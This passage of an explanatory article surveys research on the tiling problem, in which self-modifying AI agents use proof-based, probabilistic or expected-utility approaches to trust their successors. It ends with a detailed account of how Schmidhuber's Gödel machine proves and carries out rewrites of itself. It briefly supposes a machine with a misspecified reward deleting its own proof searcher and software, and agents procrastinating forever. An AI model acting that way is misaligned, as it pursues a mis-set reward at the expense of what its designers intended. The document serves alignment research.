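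### An endless sequence of theories

Giving each successor a weaker theory works until the theories run out. Herreshoff therefore looked for an infinite sequence of theories, T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, in which each theory contains Peano arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound. The first agent would reason in T_0, its successor in T_1, and so on, with each theory still weaker than the one before.

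The obvious choice is to let T_n be Peano arithmetic plus, for each formula φ(x), the axiom that for every number k, if the next theory, T_{n+1}, proves φ(k), then φ(k) is true. Each theory's definition refers to the next, and there is no last one to start from. That is not the problem with this choice, because by the recursion theorem, a program that lists the axioms of T_n for any given n can use its own text to refer to T_{n+1}.

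The problem is that all these theories are inconsistent. Let D be the statement "some theory in the sequence is consistent".

1. Suppose D is true, and T_n is a consistent theory in the sequence.
2. T_n proves that the next theory is sound and therefore consistent, so T_n proves D.
3. T_n contains Peano arithmetic, proves D and is consistent. So adding D to Peano arithmetic doesn't produce a contradiction.
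4. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself. So Peano arithmetic with D added proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic with D added is then inconsistent, which means that Peano arithmetic alone refutes D.
6. Every T_n contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves that the next theory is inconsistent. It also proves that the next theory is consistent, which is a contradiction.

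Herreshoff's repair uses ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent. It makes the trust axioms of T_n apply only if n is not a proof of a contradiction in ZF. For any particular n, a finite computation can check this condition. If ZF is consistent, the check always succeeds, so T_n still proves that the next theory is sound. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that the check succeeds for every n, because that would prove that ZF is consistent. It therefore can't establish step 2 for all n at once, and the argument fails at step 4.

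If ZF is consistent, so are the new theories. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF can't prove its own consistency, so it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "ZF is inconsistent". Within this enlarged theory, some number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Let m be the smallest such number. The trust axioms of T_m then have no effect, so T_m amounts to Peano arithmetic, which is sound. The theory before it adds to Peano arithmetic only the true claim that T_m is sound, so it is sound too, and so on back to T_0. The enlarged theory therefore proves that T_0 is consistent. If T_0 were inconsistent, the enlarged theory could also prove that, and would itself be inconsistent. The same reasoning works for every other T_n.

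Unfortunately, each T_n also proves that ZF is *inconsistent*. Suppose we add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to every theory in the sequence. Each enlarged theory can then prove that the next enlarged theory is consistent. If it weren't, the next original theory would prove that ZF is inconsistent, and since that theory is sound, ZF would be inconsistent, contrary to the new axiom. Peano arithmetic can prove this for all n at once, so the argument against the obvious version applies again, and all the enlarged theories are inconsistent. Since adding "ZF is consistent" to T_n makes it inconsistent, T_n must already prove that ZF is inconsistent.

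Herreshoff's agents can approve successors forever, but only because they falsely believe that the sequence of trust ends at a number m that encodes a contradiction in ZF.

### The procrastination paradox

That false belief can ruin a very simple task. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is to press a button once, at any time. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that it will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. It reasons this way at every step and never presses the button.

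Yudkowsky's 2013 report *The Procrastination Paradox* gives a formal version of this argument, which applies to Herreshoff's sequence. Suppose agent n reasons in T_n and leaves the button to agent n + 1 only if it can prove that some later agent will press it. It knows that agent n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof, in the next theory, that a later agent will. Since T_n proves that the next theory is sound, agent n concludes that someone will press the button, and waits. Every agent does the same. Each relies on agent m, which won't be able to trust the theory after its own and so will have to press the button itself, but no such m exists.

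An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory avoids the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares give their agent a default action, here pressing the button, and let it do something else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. Set theory can't prove its own soundness, so the agent can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

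One way to avoid both is to trust the successor only about some kinds of statement. In 2013, Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is right about statements of a limited form. These are statements that some property holds for every number ℓ, where a computation can check each case. Two examples are "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world in the first ℓ steps" and Goldbach's conjecture. "The agent will eventually press the button" doesn't have this form, because it means that the agent presses it at some step, with no limit on how late that step might be. So an agent can't use its successor's proof of that statement to justify waiting.

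This sequence lets an agent justify an unlimited number of rewrites without believing anything false. Fallenstein and Soares also show how to use it for agents that collect rewards over an infinite future. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less, so that the weights have a finite sum. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for all times t and u, A's weighted rewards up to t plus all the weight remaining after t are at least B's weighted rewards up to u. If a program can calculate the rewards and weights exactly, checking each pair of times is a finite calculation, so the comparison has the required form.

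The limited form excludes some useful mathematics. For example, a successor might prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but its parent couldn't rely on that proof, because the claim doesn't limit how many steps each sequence takes.

### Safe for an unknown number of steps

Fallenstein also found a way for every agent in the chain to use the *same* theory. The theory, here called T_κ, is Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol, κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number. No axiom specifies which number it is. For each formula φ(κ), T_κ has this trust axiom:

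> If T_κ proves φ(κ), and κ is greater than 0, then φ(κ − 1) is true.

An agent may act only if it proves that its action will keep things safe for the next κ steps. Suppose the parent knows that building a successor takes one harmless step, and that the successor will follow the same rule. It can then approve the successor as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps to protect, and the parent has nothing to prove.
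2. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only after proving in T_κ that things will be safe for κ steps from then on.
3. By the trust axiom, things will be safe for κ − 1 steps from then on.
4. Building the successor takes one harmless step. One step and κ − 1 more make κ steps, so things will be safe for κ steps from now.

The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and this can continue indefinitely. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because T_κ never proves "if T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ)". The conclusion is always about κ − 1, and the lost step doesn't matter because the parent covers it itself.

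We can prove by induction that all the theorems of T_κ are true, whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the trust axioms have no effect, and the other axioms are those of Peano arithmetic. Suppose that all the theorems are true when κ is k, and let κ be k + 1. Each trust axiom then means that if T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(k) is true. This holds because we assumed that every theorem is true when κ is k. So all the axioms are true when κ is k + 1, and therefore all the theorems are too.

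If the agent proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its designers can conclude that the action is safe for any number of steps.

This is an odd state of belief, however. The agent treats κ as one particular number, yet its successor one step later also plans for the next κ steps, whereas someone working towards a real deadline would have one fewer left. The agent also can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so for all it can prove, the period it is protecting has no steps in it. If it could prove this, the trust axiom for a formula that doesn't mention κ, such as 3 × 5 = 12, would become "if T_κ proves that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12". By Löb's theorem, T_κ would then prove that 3 × 5 = 12. Its designers can't fix this by adding an axiom that κ is 1,000, because that would imply that κ is greater than 0 and make the theory inconsistent.

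The agent doesn't put off pressing the button. To trust a successor's proof that someone will press it, the agent would need to prove that κ is greater than 0. It can't, so it can't justify waiting. For the same reason, it can't use a successor's proof of Goldbach's conjecture without checking the proof. The construction works best for goals that an agent can divide into periods of time, such as avoiding a disaster.

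### Truth and warranted assertion

Another approach is to keep one theory but require something weaker than truth. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a machine M that may perform an action once it has established a statement A. M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in M's own system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. As in the earlier Goldbach example, M can't act on this report until it has checked the proof.

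Letting M act on a proof of "A is provable", as well as on a proof of A, would solve this case. But M might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. M then couldn't act, even though either half would justify the action.

Weaver's solution uses *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. One axiom is that if A is true, then A is assertible. Weaver leaves out the reverse, "if A is assertible, then A is true", because it would guarantee every justification at once, including those that rely on this same principle. The logic also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

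These restrictions prevent a paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then by the axiom it is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. If we could also use the rule "if L is assertible, then L is true", we could conclude that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so L would be both true and false. Without the rule, the argument stops at "L is false".

Weaver proves that a system with these axioms can show that all its theorems are assertible. An extra axiom states that the main axioms are assertible, and the rules of inference preserve assertibility, so the system can prove line by line that every statement in a proof is assertible. People use the same argument to conclude that a theory is sound, but with "true" in place of "assertible". Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the system proves "if φ is provable, then φ is assertible", not "if φ is provable,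 then φ".

To make this useful, Weaver adds a rule that if A would justify an action, then "A is assertible" justifies it too. M can now act on its assistant's report. In the Goldbach example, an agent could adopt a policy of installing the candidate as soon as it learned that its system proves the conjecture.

The rule's safety depends on the axioms. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the original system is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and M could then justify anything.

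Approving a successor that acts independently is harder, because the parent must approve all its decisions in advance. Weaver suggests avoiding this by letting the successor prove theorems but not act. For self-modification, that could mean limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

Weaver also gives a rule for successors that do act. The first agent may act if it proves that its goal is "assertibly assertibly … assertible", with κ₁ repetitions. The second agent needs κ₂ repetitions, one fewer than the first (κ₁ = κ₂ + 1). The first agent can prove that the second agent's conclusions are assertible, which adds the extra repetition it needs to meet its own standard. The second agent can approve a third in the same way, and so on.

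Each κ has to be one greater than the next, forever. No whole numbers can satisfy this, because they can't keep decreasing forever. The system is still consistent, because a proof can use only finitely many of these conditions, and whole numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. Weaver called the solution nonstandard and thought it unlikely that the problem had a standard one. The rule also doesn't prevent procrastination. Activating the next agent counts as an action, so every agent could justify doing that, and none would ever achieve the goal.

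### Beliefs without introspection

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for a solution in the logic of belief. The usual logics assume *positive introspection*, which means that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. This corresponds to the third property of □ in Löb's proof. These logics also assume that an agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that the two assumptions conflict if the agent can reason about sentences that refer to its own beliefs. By Löb's argument, an agent that believes its own beliefs are consistent ends up believing a contradiction.

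Ahrenbach therefore replaces positive introspection with a weaker condition, that an agent believes something only if it thinks it might *know* it. Löb's theorem then no longer follows for beliefs. But an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of T can't drop positive introspection, because whenever T proves φ, T also proves that it proves φ.

Ahrenbach's logic also covers knowledge, where it has another problem. It assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, and that an agent knows every theorem of the logic. Let K be the sentence "the agent doesn't know K". If the agent knew K, K would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know K, which makes K true. But this argument proves K in the logic, so the agent does know K, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind in 1960, and it doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach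 has removed the conflict for belief but not for knowledge, and doesn't offer a rule for approving successors.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A related difficulty affects agents that reason with probabilities. Let G be the sentence "you assign me less than 30%". If an agent gives G less than 30% and knows this, it can see that G is true and should give it 100%. If it gives G 30% or more and knows this, it can see that G is false and should give it 0%. So an agent that knows its own probabilities cannot consistently assign one to G.

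Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They let the agent know its own probabilities to any degree of accuracy short of perfection. Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent gives to φ. For all rational numbers a and b, their reflection principle is:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

G is the statement that the agent gives G a probability below 30 per cent. The agent sets this probability at exactly 30 per cent. It is certain that the probability is between 29 and 31 per cent, and even between 29.999 and 30.001, but not that it is exactly 30. It gives a 30 per cent chance that the probability is slightly lower, which would make G true. Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities can be assigned consistently in this way.

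No program can compute these probabilities, even approximately, because they give every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every refutable statement a probability of 0. The reflection principle also concerns knowing one's own probabilities, which is different from expecting them to be accurate. Christiano and colleagues did not turn it into a rule for approving successors. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is open to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems, so replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't by itself prevent the paradox.

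Later work at MIRI modelled agents that use *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that can predict the output of any computation, including the agent's own. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski points out that trust is easy for such agents because they can predict exactly what their successors will do. Relying on such predictions gives up the Vingean principle.

### Self-trust in logical induction

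*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an agent, called a *logical inductor*, that improves its probabilities over time and can run on an ordinary computer, though far too slowly to be practical. On each day n, it gives every sentence φ a probability P_n(φ), which works like a price in a betting market. It sets these prices so that no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

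Suppose φ_n is the sentence "program n halts within 2^n steps". On day n, the inductor may not have time to run the program, but it will by a later day f(n), such as day 4^n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the inductor comes to trust its later probabilities in this sense:

> E_n[1(φ_n) · I_n] ≳ p_n · E_n[I_n]

E_n is the expected value the inductor calculates on day n, and 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. I_n measures whether the later probability P_f(n)(φ_n) is above a threshold p_n. It is 0 up to p_n, then rises linearly to 1 over a small margin δ_n and stays there. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to 0 as n increases. The theorem holds for any sentences φ_n, thresholds p_n and positive margins δ_n that a program can generate efficiently. The day f(n) must be later than n and computable in time polynomial in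 f(n).

Dividing both sides by E_n[I_n] gives the rough reading that if the inductor supposes it will later give φ_n a probability above 90 per cent, it now gives φ_n a probability of at least about 90 per cent. This reading is reliable only if E_n[I_n] stays well above 0.

The theorem needs a gradual threshold because a sharp one would fail for the sentence "on day f(n), you will not give me a probability above 90%". This sentence is false if its later probability is above 90%. The inductor's probability for it settles very close to 90%, where the gradual threshold I_n is close to 0, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0.

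The theorem's guarantee holds only in the long run, so an agent deciding whether to approve a rewrite today could still be badly wrong. In the discussion of *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor calls logical induction the best computable approach available, but notes that it only guarantees that bad influences have a finite effect on the probabilities over an infinite run. The theorem is also about beliefs, while an agent approving a successor needs to know whether the successor's *actions* will be good. Demski mentions a colleague's limited result that extends logical induction to decisions, and says this area has the clearest open problems.

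### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor's own solution uses proof again, and is set in a puzzle from an earlier online discussion. A program must answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. It should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but every successor in any chain must also take the chocolate.

Here, a program is *good* if every finite chain of successors that starts with it takes the chocolate. The natural design accepts a successor if T proves that the successor is good. But to accept a copy of itself, the program needs T to prove that every provably good program is good. Some programs refuse the chocolate, so T would have to prove that it never proves any of them good, and therefore that it is consistent.

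Payor changes the standard by defining a program as *acceptable* if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T *proves* to be acceptable. The definition refers to itself only inside a statement about what T proves, so the method behind the quine can produce it. The new program takes the chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when T proves that the successor is acceptable, so it meets the definition by design. T can prove this in one line, and the program therefore accepts a copy of itself.

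The program's designers, rather than the program itself, infer from T's proof that a successor is acceptable. If they believe T is sound, they can follow any chain of successors and conclude that each program in it takes the chocolate.

Payor shows that this rule for approving successors accepts every successor that the natural design accepts, but also calls it "quite brittle". For example, it rejects a program that accepts successors after proving only that a proof of their acceptability *exists*. Payor credits the idea to a commenter who had suggested it 13 years earlier.

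The rule works because each program has to take the chocolate itself. If the task is to press a button once, the procrastination paradox returns. Suppose we call a program acceptable if it either presses the button or hands the job to a successor that T proves to be acceptable. A lazy program that always hands the job to a copy of itself is then acceptable if and only if T proves that it is acceptable. This makes "the lazy program is acceptable" a Henkin sentence, which T proves by Löb's theorem. The lazy program therefore counts as acceptable, even though neither it nor any of its copies ever presses the button.

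### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

Demski has given up on proofs of this kind. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski explains that results based on probability seem strong enough and involve "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Demski would rather prove that a whole system is safe, and that its safety properties will hold after it modifies itself, than have the system prove that each of its actions is safe.

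*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, follows this approach for agents that maximise expected utility using updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses an action for each observation it might make, and always judges these choices by its original beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned project page, restates one of their theorems. Under certain assumptions, the agent never expects a self-modification to do better than the best action that leaves its design alone. This result amounts to a rule for approving successors, because an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility has no reason to replace its design.

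Two of the assumptions explain most of the result. Suppose the agent could modify itself to force its later self to turn left at a junction. The fairness assumption is that this modification has the same expected utility as some action that leaves the design alone, followed by a later decision to turn left. Outcomes therefore depend on what the agent does, not on how it came to do it. The second assumption is that the agent expects its later self, choosing freely, to do as well as the best combination of present and later choices. Together, these assumptions imply that forcing a left turn can't have higher expected utility than letting the later self decide.

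This second assumption already contains much of the trust that the theorem is meant to establish. The theorem also requires the agent to know all the logical consequences of its beliefs (*logical omniscience*), but real agents don't know them all.

The project page describes an attempt to remove this requirement. It shows that if the agent expects its later self to fall short of the best combination of choices by at most ε, then it cannot expect any self-modification to beat keeping its current design by more than ε. It also argues that, for agents that learn from experience, this shortfall shrinks to zero on average. The basic version of this argument still assumes that the agent's choices in different situations are independent. As with logical induction, the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it could allow a serious mistake in an early rewrite.

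*Communication & Trust*, a later paper described in Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), relaxes a different assumption. The earlier paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work and have known effects. The later one allows that any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning. This is more realistic, since a program can damage itself by accident, but Demski considers it only an incremental improvement.

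In 2024, Demski knew of no one else still working on tiling, and thought the results were far from giving engineers useful advice. Four people joined the project as mentees in 2025, and two of them became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*. Demski's mentor profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, describes a project about trust between two different logical inductors. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy, the other represents AI progress, and the question is when one should trust the other. The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues doesn't answer this, because it covers only an inductor's trust in its own later probabilities.

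## How the Gödel machine rewrites itself after a proof

The Gödel machine needs a proof that making a particular rewrite now has a higher expected utility than carrying on without it, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent needs a proof of safety. Schmidhuber described the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003, revised until 2006), down to the instructions the machine uses to write its proofs.

In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber explains that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine when someone loads the right software, and that it still can't compute anything other computers can't.

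### What the machine stores

A Gödel machine runs in numbered cycles until the end of its lifetime, cycle T, which its designers may not know in advance. Its storage at cycle t is one string of bits, s(t). Some stretches of this string have names:

| Name | Contents |
|---|---|
| time | The number of the current cycle, which only the hardware can change |
| x | Inputs from the environment, including rewards |
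| y | Outputs to the environment |
| p | The machine's program |
| switchprog | A candidate rewrite |
| proof | The lines of the proof in progress |
| switchbit | 0 at first; changing it to 1 commits the machine to running switchprog |

At the start, the program p has two working parts. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are worthwhile. The program alternates between them, giving each a fixed share of the time.

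The candidate in switchprog is a program that changes p when it runs, not a new version of p. It can be a few instructions that replace one routine, or it can overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher.

The program p also contains the searcher's axioms. The hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the storage from one cycle to the next. The reward axioms specify the resources that computation uses and which inputs count as rewards. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward increases by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The environment axioms contain what the designers know about the outside world. They may know enough to predict it completely, or they may know only that it follows some unknown computer program. Standard axioms for arithmetic and probability let the machine reason about uncertain events.

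The initial-state axioms describe p itself. Schmidhuber points out that this isn't circular, because software can include a program that prints that software, as a quine does.

Finally, the utility axioms define the machine's goal. Schmidhuber's standard choice is

> u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward at cycle τ, and E_μ is the expected value under μ, a probability distribution over the environment's reactions. The utility u is therefore the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. If the machine gets a reward of 1 for each number it doubles correctly and is expected to get another 500 right, u is 500, however many it has already doubled. Designers can choose another utility function, such as one based on the worst case instead of the average.

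### Six instructions for writing proofs

The searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. Besides ordinary arithmetic, a proof technique can use six special instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom(n) | Adds axiom number n to the proof |
| apply-rule(k, m, n) | Applies inference rule k to lines m and n, and adds the result |
| delete-theorem(m) | Deletes line m to free storage |
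| set-switchprog(m, n) | Copies bits m to n of the technique's working storage into switchprog |
| state2theorem(m, n) | Reads bits m to n of the machine's storage and adds their contents as a theorem |
| check() | Tests whether the last line justifies running switchprog and, if so, starts the switch |

The searcher stops any technique that tries to apply a rule that doesn't fit, so every line of a proof is an axiom, an observation or a valid consequence of earlier lines. As a result, check() only needs to examine the last line.

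The instruction state2theorem lets the machine use facts it has observed but not derived. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls state2theorem(6, 9) at cycle 7,770,000 and gets the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. The two cycle numbers differ because the instruction took time to run. The machine can use observations like this to learn from its environment, or to find out what a program outputs by running it.

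Reading the storage can change it, which was von Neumann's objection to self-inspection. For example, the hardware's record of which instruction comes next changes many times while a program tries to read it. So state2theorem first tests whether the chosen bits will stay the same while they are read, and adds nothing to the proof if they might change.

### The statement the machine has to prove

The check() instruction looks for a *target theorem*, which has this form:

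> u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The sign ⊕ means "with this change made". Each side is the utility of the machine's state at cycle t₁, with switchbit set to 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The inequality means that running switchprog at cycle t₁ has a higher utility than ignoring it and letting p continue.

The theorem refers to a particular future cycle, t₁, because the machine keeps changing while it checks the proof and prepares to switch, and because the value of a rewrite depends on how much of the machine's life is left. The proof technique therefore chooses a t₁ some way ahead. When check() finds a target theorem, it tests whether there is still time to set switchbit before t₁. If there isn't, the machine carries on as before. Otherwise, check() sets switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁, and hands control to switchprog,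 which can rewrite everything except parts reserved for the hardware, such as time and x.

### One run, from axiom to switch

One task Schmidhuber suggests is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture as quickly as possible. The reward is 1/t, where t is the time the machine takes to find and verify the first proof. His example of an easy rewrite is making a routine in the proof searcher twice as fast.

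To combine the two, suppose that the machine uses the same routine for comparing formulas in its work on the conjecture and in its search for rewrites. The routine takes 2,000 cycles per call, and a proof technique has found a version that takes 1,000. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the machine does the same work in the same order with either version, whatever the clock shows. The run could then go as follows:

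1. The technique uses set-switchprog to store a short program that will overwrite the old routine with the new one.
2. It uses get-axiom to add the axioms about the hardware, the reward and the text of p.
3. It uses state2theorem to record that, at cycle 7,000,000, p still has its original text and switchprog contains the candidate.
4. It chooses cycle 9,000,000 as t₁. With apply-rule, it proves that p and switchprog will still be the same at that cycle. It also proves that, if they are, switching then has a higher utility than not switching. Together, these two results give the target theorem.
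5. Along the way, it uses delete-theorem to remove lines it no longer needs.
6. At cycle 8,400,000, it calls check(), which recognises the target theorem, finds that there is enough time, and sets switchbit to 1. Once the clock has passed 9,000,000, switchprog takes over.
7. The candidate overwrites the old routine, sets switchbit back to 0 and returns control to p.

Comparing the utilities in step 4 takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose the rewrite takes 50,000 cycles and the new routine saves 1,000 cycles per call, so the machine recovers those 50,000 cycles after 50 calls. If the technique can prove that settling the conjecture will take at least 1,000 more calls, the rewritten machine will finish at least 950,000 cycles earlier than the unchanged one and therefore receive a larger reward.

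As Schmidhuber notes, the Gödel machine only has to prove which of the two versions has the higher utility. It doesn't have to calculate when either version would finish or what its expected reward is.

### Why waiting would not be better

A machine that takes the first improvement it finds might miss a much better one. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to rule this out. It states that if the axioms are consistent, running switchprog after proving a target theorem has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different rewrite later.

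The proof depends on what happens if switchbit stays at 0. The machine then continues to run p, which keeps searching and will carry out any later rewrite it proves worthwhile. The utility of not switching therefore accounts for both the benefits of those rewrites and the time it takes to find them.

For example, suppose that a machine has 1,000 cycles left and earns 1 per cycle. It has found rewrite A, which would earn 2 per cycle. If it keeps searching, it will later find rewrite B, which earns 5 per cycle, and prove that B is worthwhile. Ignoring the time needed to switch, the totals are:

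| Situation | Switch to A now | Continue without A | Target theorem for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deletes the searcher, and B is 100 cycles away | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 100 × 1 + 900 × 5 = 4,600 | False |
| A deletes the searcher, and B is 900 cycles away | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 900 × 1 + 100 × 5 = 1,400 | True |
| A keeps the searcher, and B is 100 cycles away in either case | 100 × 2 + 900 × 5 = 4,700 | 100 × 1 + 900 × 5 = 4,600 | True |

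A gate that compared only the rewards per cycle, 2 and 1, would accept A in all three situations. The Gödel machine rejects A when B is close and A would prevent it from finding B.

A proof technique therefore has to take account of rewrites that the machine hasn't found yet. Sometimes this is easy. In the Goldbach run, the rewritten machine would find everything the unchanged machine would find, only sooner. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) gives another easy case. The machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof can show that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing. No later discovery could earn more per cycle, so the machine would gain nothing by waiting for a better rewrite.

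### What "optimal" depends on

The theorem doesn't mean the machine has found the best possible program. In the second row of the table, running B immediately would earn 5,000, but the machine doesn't have B yet. Switching to A is optimal only for a machine whose searcher needs another 900 cycles to find B. With a faster searcher, waiting for B might be better.

Optimality also depends on the utility function. If the designers reward the wrong thing, the machine will look for the best way to get that reward. In the lever example, it might delete its proof searcher and most of its other software, because it needs only a short loop that presses the lever.

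The theorem also requires the axioms to be true, or at least never to lead to a false target theorem. Schmidhuber assumes only that they are consistent, as do Zhang and colleagues when they apply the theorem to their introspective programs, but consistency isn't enough. For example, a mistaken hardware axiom might imply that the new routine takes 1,000 cycles when it really takes 4,000. This needn't contradict any other axiom, so the machine could prove the target theorem and then make itself slower. If it timed the routine first and recorded the result with state2theorem, it would have a contradiction, from which it could prove every target theorem.

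The theorem is about *expected* utility, so even when the axioms are true, a good decision can have a disappointing result. For example, a machine might rewrite its problem solver to run an experiment and learn only that its old behaviour was best. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever prove a target theorem. Like any system that requires proof before a change, the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove.

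### Rewrites that lead to further rewrites

A rewrite can replace the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function u, so a change that looks good could lead to disastrous ones later. Schmidhuber's 2009 paper addresses this by having u count rewards until the end of the machine's life, so a proof that the first rewrite is worthwhile has to account for all the later rewrites it makes possible. For the same reason, Schmidhuber argues, one target theorem covers every level of self-improvement, and the machine doesn't need one system for improving itself, a second for improving the first, and so on.

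This makes the target theorem a very strong statement. If the new program bases its later decisions on proofs, the old program may have to prove that those proofs are reliable, which raises the self-reference problem that Fallenstein and Soares studied.

The same rule protects the machine's goal. Suppose a candidate would replace u with a function that credits the machine with a million units of reward in every cycle. The machine evaluates this candidate with its present utility function, which counts only rewards as the present axioms define them. The new function wouldn't bring in any more of those rewards, so the machine wouldn't adopt it. The machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is worthwhile according to the old one.

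The Gödel machine can also change its axioms if it first proves that the change would increase its expected utility. For example, it might add a theorem it has already proved, so that later proofs can use the theorem without proving it again.

### Accepting changes that do no harm

Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine then makes a rewrite as soon as it proves that the rewrite won't lower its expected utility. The conclusion of the optimality theorem becomes that switching is at least as good as waiting.

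In the Goldbach example, the machine earns nothing with either routine if it never settles the conjecture. To prove that the faster routine is strictly better, it therefore has to prove that it has some chance of settling the conjecture within its lifetime, and its axioms may not be strong enough for that. The relaxed version doesn't require this proof, because the faster routine earns more if the machine succeeds and no less if it fails. But the relaxed version also allows pointless changes, such as renaming a variable, if they don't reduce the reward.

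Schmidhuber illustrates the relaxed version with an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The agent doesn't have time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that it should change its plan and leave now, because otherwise it will go hungry. This rewrite affects only the next half hour, and the agent can decide on the details of the route later. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites like this to be easier to justify than a complete redesign.

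### How the search divides its time

The optimality theorem holds for any initial proof searcher, including a very slow one. A simple searcher could try all possible proofs in order of length, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher goes through proof techniques instead. A short technique that contains a loop can write a very long proof, so the searcher may find that proof early.

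The searcher gives each technique w a prior probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions and w is l(w) instructions long, P(w) can be K^(−l(w)), so each additional instruction makes a technique K times less probable. The search proceeds in phases. In phase i, it runs each technique whose probability is at least 2^(−i) for at most 2^i × P(w) steps, then undoes any changes the technique made to its working storage.

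| Phase | Steps if P(w) = 1/8 | Steps if P(w) = 1/64 | Steps if P(w) = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | not yet tried | not yet tried |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | not yet tried |
| 10 | 128 | 16 | 1 |
| 13 | 1,024 | 128 | 8 |

The probabilities sum to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, not counting the time spent undoing changes. A technique with probability 1/8 gets at most 2^i/8 steps.

Suppose some technique w can prove target theorems of difficulty k in f(k) steps. It succeeds no later than the first phase i in which 2^i × P(w) is at least f(k). In that phase, 2^i is at most 2f(k)/P(w). Each phase is twice as long as the last, so all the phases up to that point take at most 4f(k)/P(w) steps, again not counting the undoing.

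The factor 1/P(w) depends on the technique but not on k, so Schmidhuber can state that the search takes O(f(k)) steps, or at most a constant multiple of f(k). Up to that constant, the search is as fast as the best technique, and nobody has to know in advance which technique that is.

But the constant can be enormous. For a technique of 20 instructions in a language with ten possible instructions, 1/P(w) is 10^20. Schmidhuber notes that the guarantee is useful only if the machine runs long enough to make up for this factor.

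If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher saves the technique that worked. It then spends half its time on techniques that begin with the most recently saved one and the other half on new techniques, which can also use the saved ones as subroutines.

The machine can also rewrite the search schedule. Every cycle spent on the search uses up part of the machine's life, so the constant factors that O() notation ignores still affect its utility. If the machine can prove that testing techniques in a different order would increase its expected reward, it can replace the schedule.

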